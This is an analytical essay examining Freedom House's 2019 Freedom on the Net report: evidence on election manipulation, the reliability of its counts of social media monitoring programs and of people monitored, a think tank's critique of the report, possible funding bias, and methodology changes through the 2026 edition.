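Freedom House documented election manipulation but did not show that it changed results. Shahbaz and Funk often follow a case with the outcome. For example, Bangladesh's ruling party and its allies won all but 12 of 300 seats, and a reported 89 percent of Egyptian voters approved the amendments. But Bangladesh's election also involved violence and other irregularities, and there was no real debate before Egypt's referendum, so the effect of the internet restrictions can't be separated from everything else.

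The same problem arises in Brazil. Many voters wanted change after a long corruption scandal, and a court decision had forced the jailed front-runner, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, to withdraw. PBS's *WhatsApp skewed Brazilian election, showing social media's danger to democracy* concluded that misinformation alone did not give Bolsonaro his 55 percent of the vote. According to DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch*, encryption makes WhatsApp's role almost impossible to measure, although the most-shared images there were false or out of context.

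One marketer's experience suggests that reaching people was easier than persuading them. Luiz Rodrigues Junior told BBC News that he had tested adding people to groups with neutral names such as "End corruption in the election", where his staff would start debates and post in support of their cause. Half of the people left, and he dropped the method because keeping the discussions on track would have taken a very large number of employees.

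Later research has generally found small effects or none. Before Brazil's 2022 election, Tiago Ventura and colleagues paid some participants to avoid images, videos and audio on WhatsApp for three weeks (*Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*). These participants remembered seeing fewer false rumors than the comparison group, but they were not measurably better at telling true from false and were no less polarized. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election and found no meaningful relationship between seeing the accounts' posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

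These studies measured individuals over short periods, so they can't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close race. They also don't show what happens when a government shuts down mobile internet and the opposition can't organize or report fraud.

Artificial intelligence has made false content cheaper to produce, but cost may not have been the main obstacle. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They judged that people could have made the deceptive content in the other half without AI at little extra cost.

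Chatbot conversations are a more serious concern. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed people's stated preferences more than video advertisements typically do. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and a real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

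### The election recommendations

Freedom House asked the US Congress to pass three bills:

- **The Honest Ads Act** would have extended disclosure rules to online campaign advertising. Large platforms would have had to keep a public copy of each advertisement, with its target audience, number of views and buyer.
- **The Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act** would have let the Federal Trade Commission require the disclosure of bots that imitate people, and banned campaigns from using them.
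- **The Protecting American Votes and Elections Act** would have required paper ballots and audits in federal elections.

The first two bills would have done little about the practices in Brazil and India, even if those countries had passed similar laws. A public file of advertisements wouldn't include messages in private WhatsApp groups, and a rule about bots wouldn't apply to human volunteers.

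None of the three became law before that Congress ended in January 2021. The House of Representatives passed the For the People Act, a larger package covering online advertising and paper ballots, in 2019 and again in 2021, but it failed in the Senate. In 2022 the Federal Election Commission adopted a narrower rule that requires disclaimers on paid online political advertisements but doesn't require a public archive of them. Paper ballots made the most progress, and by 2024 nearly all American votes had a paper record, mostly because states had replaced their paperless machines.

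## How well do the report's counts hold up?

The count of 40 countries is a reasonable rough guide to how many governments were acquiring tools to monitor social media, but much weaker evidence of how many were using them. *The Crisis of Social Media* (2019), Freedom House's summary booklet, doesn't define an "advanced" program. Freedom House didn't set a minimum for how many accounts a program had to cover or how much of the work software had to do.

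Freedom House also described the 40 programs differently in different places. In the booklet, it wrote that governments had "instituted" them. For Asia, however, it counted programs "under development or in use", which could include a new unit with no working software. In its press release, Freedom House (2019) wrote only that it had "found evidence of" programs. It made the strongest claim in an abridged version of the booklet, where it named Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines among the countries "monitoring their citizens' social media behavior".

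The surveillance chapter by Shahbaz and Funk describes tools or programs in 12 countries. The table sorts them by the strongest evidence the chapter gives for each.

| Strongest evidence | Countries |
|---|---|
| Reports that authorities had used monitoring on particular people | China, United Kingdom, United States |
| An announced program or unit | Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Training for a unit still being set up | Philippines |
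| Tenders or budget allocations | Bangladesh, Nigeria, Russia |
| A reported sale | Angola, Kazakhstan, Kenya |

So for nine of the 12, the chapter shows that a government wanted or was obtaining a monitoring system, but not that it was running one. The only evidence on Angola and Kenya is a sentence saying that the Israeli companies Verint and WebIntPro had "reportedly sold" them software. Shahbaz and Funk wrote that Russia had used sophisticated tools for many years, but the documents they cited were tenders from 2012 and 2019.

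Pakistan is a borderline case. It announced a monitoring program in February 2019, and a month later its Interior Ministry began investigating journalists and activists who had posted in support of Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered Saudi journalist. The chapter also has a photograph of a police officer in Lahore watching social media channels. Pakistani officials were clearly reading people's posts, but they could have done that without the new program.

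Freedom House had more evidence than it printed in the chapter, including the full country reports and the surveillance data file published with the main essay by Shahbaz and Funk. But authors usually choose their better examples for an overview, so the evidence for the other 28 countries is probably no stronger on average. The count may also be too low because governments often keep these programs secret, which is why Freedom House wrote "at least 40".

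Shahbaz and Funk also claimed that the use of these programs was "accelerating", because 15 of the 40 countries had started or expanded one in the past year. That shows growth, but to show acceleration they would also have needed the number for the year before, which they didn't give.

### Were nearly 3 billion people monitored?

Freedom House wrote in the booklet that "89% of internet users—or nearly 3 billion people—are being monitored". The 89 percent refers to users in the 65 countries covered, not to users worldwide:

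- The world had about 3.8 billion internet users, and 87 percent of them, or 3.3 billion, lived in the 65 countries.
- 89 percent of 3.3 billion is about 2.9 billion.
- 2.9 billion is about 77 percent of all internet users.

The booklet's user figures for the 65 countries add up to 3.32 billion, which confirms that the 89 percent is a share of users in those countries. If it were a share of all 3.8 billion users worldwide, it would come to 3.4 billion people, more than all the users in the 65 countries. The Washington Times (2019) presented it as a share of the 3.8 billion. The mistake was easy to make because Freedom House didn't specify which users it meant and gave some other figures in the booklet as shares of all users worldwide.

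The same figures show that to reach 89 percent, Freedom House must have counted India, which had 466 million users, as having a monitoring program. The other 64 countries together had only 86 percent of the users covered. Yet Shahbaz and Funk don't describe an Indian monitoring program in their chapter. If India's program turned out to be only a plan and Freedom House removed it, the 89 percent would fall to about 75 percent.

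The phrase "are being monitored" is a larger problem, because the figure includes every internet user in a country with a monitoring program, whether or not the program collected anything about them. China and the United States account for 1.04 billion of the people counted. The chapter's American examples involve specific agencies watching travelers, activists and protest groups, but the total includes all 285.5 million American users. In the United Kingdom, the London police reportedly monitored nearly 9,000 activists, or about one in 7,000 of the country's 63.1 million users.

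Even in China, the largest number documented in the chapter is smaller than the total. A security researcher found an unprotected database with the profiles, messages and files of some 364 million Chinese users, which the police could track by hand. That is a little under half of China's 756 million users.

The claim could be true in a weaker sense, since software that searches all public posts for a phrase does, in a way, check everyone who posts publicly. But many internet users post nothing or post only to friends, and few of the programs in the chapter are known to search a whole platform. Freedom House could accurately have written that nearly 3 billion people lived in countries where it had found evidence of a program.

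### Other measures of surveillance

Two other projects have measured government surveillance across many countries, but neither can confirm the report's count of 40 countries. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published Steven Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index in September 2019. Feldstein found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using artificial intelligence for surveillance. He counted facial recognition, "smart city" networks of cameras and sensors, and software that helps police analyze crime data, but not social media monitoring, so a country could correctly appear in one count and not the other.

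V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on each country how comprehensively the government monitors political content on social media. The five possible answers range from almost no monitoring to monitoring of virtually everything. This scale distinguishes a government that watches a few activists from one that watches most of the population, whereas Freedom House's count treats them alike. But the experts are estimating something governments try to hide, and a country's general reputation for repression may influence their answers.

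### The 2020 critique

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that wanted the State Department to stop funding the series, published a detailed critique of the 2019 edition by Robert Atkinson and Michael McLaughlin. They called the method opaque and the report ideological. They thought Freedom House combined an old libertarian belief that governments should leave the internet alone with a progressive distrust of large companies. They focused mainly on the US score and did not discuss the count of 40.

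Atkinson and McLaughlin asked how many cases of abuse count as "a lot versus a little", and how American cases compare with those elsewhere. They also complained that Freedom House had marked the United States down for questionable computer crime prosecutions from 2015 or earlier. Calling the scores "opaque" seems too strong, since Freedom House publishes the questions, the points and its reasons, though readers still can't tell from these why the United States received 2 points for surveillance rather than 3. The charge of opacity would be fairer if it were about the count of 40 countries, because Freedom House published no threshold for it.

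Some of Atkinson and McLaughlin's examples of ideology are convincing. The United States lost points partly because a few large companies dominate its broadband market and because regulators had repealed net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. People who care equally about free expression disagree about both issues. Atkinson and McLaughlin also pointed out that sparsely populated countries lose points for expensive connections, even though networks cost more to build there.

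They also found it unfair that the United States received only 1 of 3 points on cyberattacks when Russia and China were responsible for many of the attacks. But under its methodology, Freedom House rates the freedoms people actually have and considers the actions of nonstate actors as well as governments. A journalist whose account has been hacked is less free, no matter who hacked it. A country's score therefore reflects more than its government's conduct, although news coverage often treats it as a grade for the government.

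Atkinson and McLaughlin's broadest charge was that Freedom House treats ordinary law enforcement as repression. They cited the question "Are there laws that assign criminal penalties or civil liability for online activities?" and asked whether Freedom House wanted piracy and hacking to be legal. It doesn't, at least according to its methodology, which allows governments to restrict some rights. A restriction has to be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, meaning it goes no further than the aim requires. It should also be transparent and open to appeal. This standard would easily allow a law against breaking into bank accounts but not one against insulting the president.

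Atkinson and McLaughlin knew that Freedom House accepted some restrictions but argued that, in practice, it often ignored the difference between acceptable and unacceptable ones. They quoted passages from the 2011 and 2015 editions that listed laws against child pornography among the limits on American internet users. The current question is clearer than the one they quoted. It asks about penalties for online activities, "particularly those that are protected under international human rights standards".

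Atkinson and McLaughlin disagreed most directly with the 2019 edition about social media monitoring. They noted that posts are often "open and available for anyone to see", and thought the government should be able to check a person's accounts before granting a visa. Shahbaz and Funk rejected the idea that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public places, and objected to indiscriminate monitoring even of public posts because it treats everyone as a suspect.

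It could be proportionate for an officer to read one applicant's public posts because of a specific concern, since the officer learns roughly what any acquaintance could. A system that stores every applicant's posts and contacts can reveal their religion, politics and friendships, though most of them have given no cause for suspicion. To be proportionate, such a system would need strong evidence that it prevents serious harm, and Shahbaz and Funk found little or no public evidence that it does. Atkinson and McLaughlin themselves wanted oversight of such programs and a public discussion of whether they work. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments may run the programs before that evidence exists.

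Freedom House applies this standard in its scores but did not announce a similar test for its count of 40 countries. The count could therefore include a country with a narrow, lawful program alongside China.

Atkinson and McLaughlin objected to the US scores on eight questions, on which the country lost a total of 16 points. With full marks on all eight, the United States would have scored 93 instead of 77 and ranked third, just behind Estonia. They put its actual rank at seventh, but it was tied for fifth with Australia and the United Kingdom. Other democracies would presumably gain as well if Freedom House dropped the same questions. The critique is therefore a good reason not to make much of small differences between democracies, but it does little to weaken the contrast between them and China, which Atkinson and McLaughlin also considered a severe violator of internet freedom.

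### Did American funding bias the results?

Freedom House "operated independently" despite its US government funding, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Internet freedom declines in US, Germany* (2025). Freedom House wrote in the 2025 edition's acknowledgements that donors do not influence the content of its publications, but this is weak evidence because most organizations in its position would write the same.

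In 2016, the political scientist Nils Steiner tested Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* for bias by comparing it with other ratings of democracy. He found strong evidence that before 1988 Freedom House favored countries with close ties to the United States, and weaker, less consistent evidence for later years. *Freedom on the Net* is newer and uses different questions, so his findings are a reason to check it for bias but don't show that it has any.

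The 2019 scores rule out blatant favoritism toward American allies, since Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are all American security partners and all scored below 30. A bias of a few points would be much harder to detect. Repeating Steiner's comparison with V-Dem's ratings of digital repression might reveal one, but both sets of ratings depend on expert opinion and could share some biases.

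The US score fell by three points in the first edition published after the State Department ended its grant on 4 March 2025. This timing is weak evidence that the money had been protecting the score. The score had also fallen three years in a row up to 2019, while the State Department was paying, and the government's detention of foreigners over their posts is enough to explain part of the later drop. Freedom House also changed how it produced the scores in 2025, so any effect of the funding would be difficult to isolate.

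Freedom House's other donors have interests too. For 2025 they included the Dutch foreign ministry, Google and Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. Countries lose points in the index for blocking VPNs and weakening encryption. Freedom House opposed both practices long before Proton funded it, but Proton benefits from that position.

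### Can the count be updated?

The 2026 edition has no new count of social media monitoring programs. Vesteinsson's overview essay instead reports that 10 of 38 countries had proposed, passed or implemented laws requiring age checks for social media or other nonpornographic content. A repeat of the 2019 count for the 2026 edition could not exceed 38, so a result below 40 would not mean that monitoring had become less common. V-Dem's yearly ratings are a better starting point for tracking a trend.

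The number of countries fell because of the funding cuts. When the American funding stopped, Freedom House had to end its longstanding contracts with researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025). For the 2025 edition, its staff researched and scored all 72 countries themselves and wrote short summaries instead of full country reports. They consulted outside experts on the scores for most countries and on the summaries for fewer. The 2025 acknowledgements list 17 named experts, three organizations, and anonymous experts from four countries. More than 70 analysts worked on the 2019 edition.

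For 2026 Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries and kept 38, chosen to cover a range of regions, political systems and types of internet control. Hendrix and Jahangir reported that staff again wrote the summaries and consulted independent experts on only some of the countries. A small team may apply the questions more consistently than dozens of authors did, but it is more likely to miss a local arrest or an unpublished order to block a website, particularly where few journalists work in English.

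These changes make it risky to compare totals across editions:

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | 65 | 38 |
| Scores that fell | 33 (51%) | 16 (42%) |
| Scores that rose | 16 (25%) | 8 (21%) |
| Scores that did not change | 16 (25%) | 14 (37%) |

The table is not good evidence that the decline has slowed, because the countries are different and a score might stay the same either because nothing happened or because nobody on the team heard about what did. Freedom House's statement that internet freedom declined for the 16th year in a row is safer, since it is based on comparing each country with its own previous score, but for 2026 it covers only 38 countries.

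Shares of the world's internet users are even easier to misread. In 2019, 20 percent of them lived in countries rated Free, and Hendrix and Jahangir gave the figure for 2026 as 9.1 percent. Some of the drop may be real, and some may come from rapid growth in the number of users elsewhere. But the Free share also falls when Freedom House stops covering a Free country, even if nothing has changed for that country's users. It is safer to compare the scores of a single country that appears in both editions, though a change of a point or two could still come from the new method.
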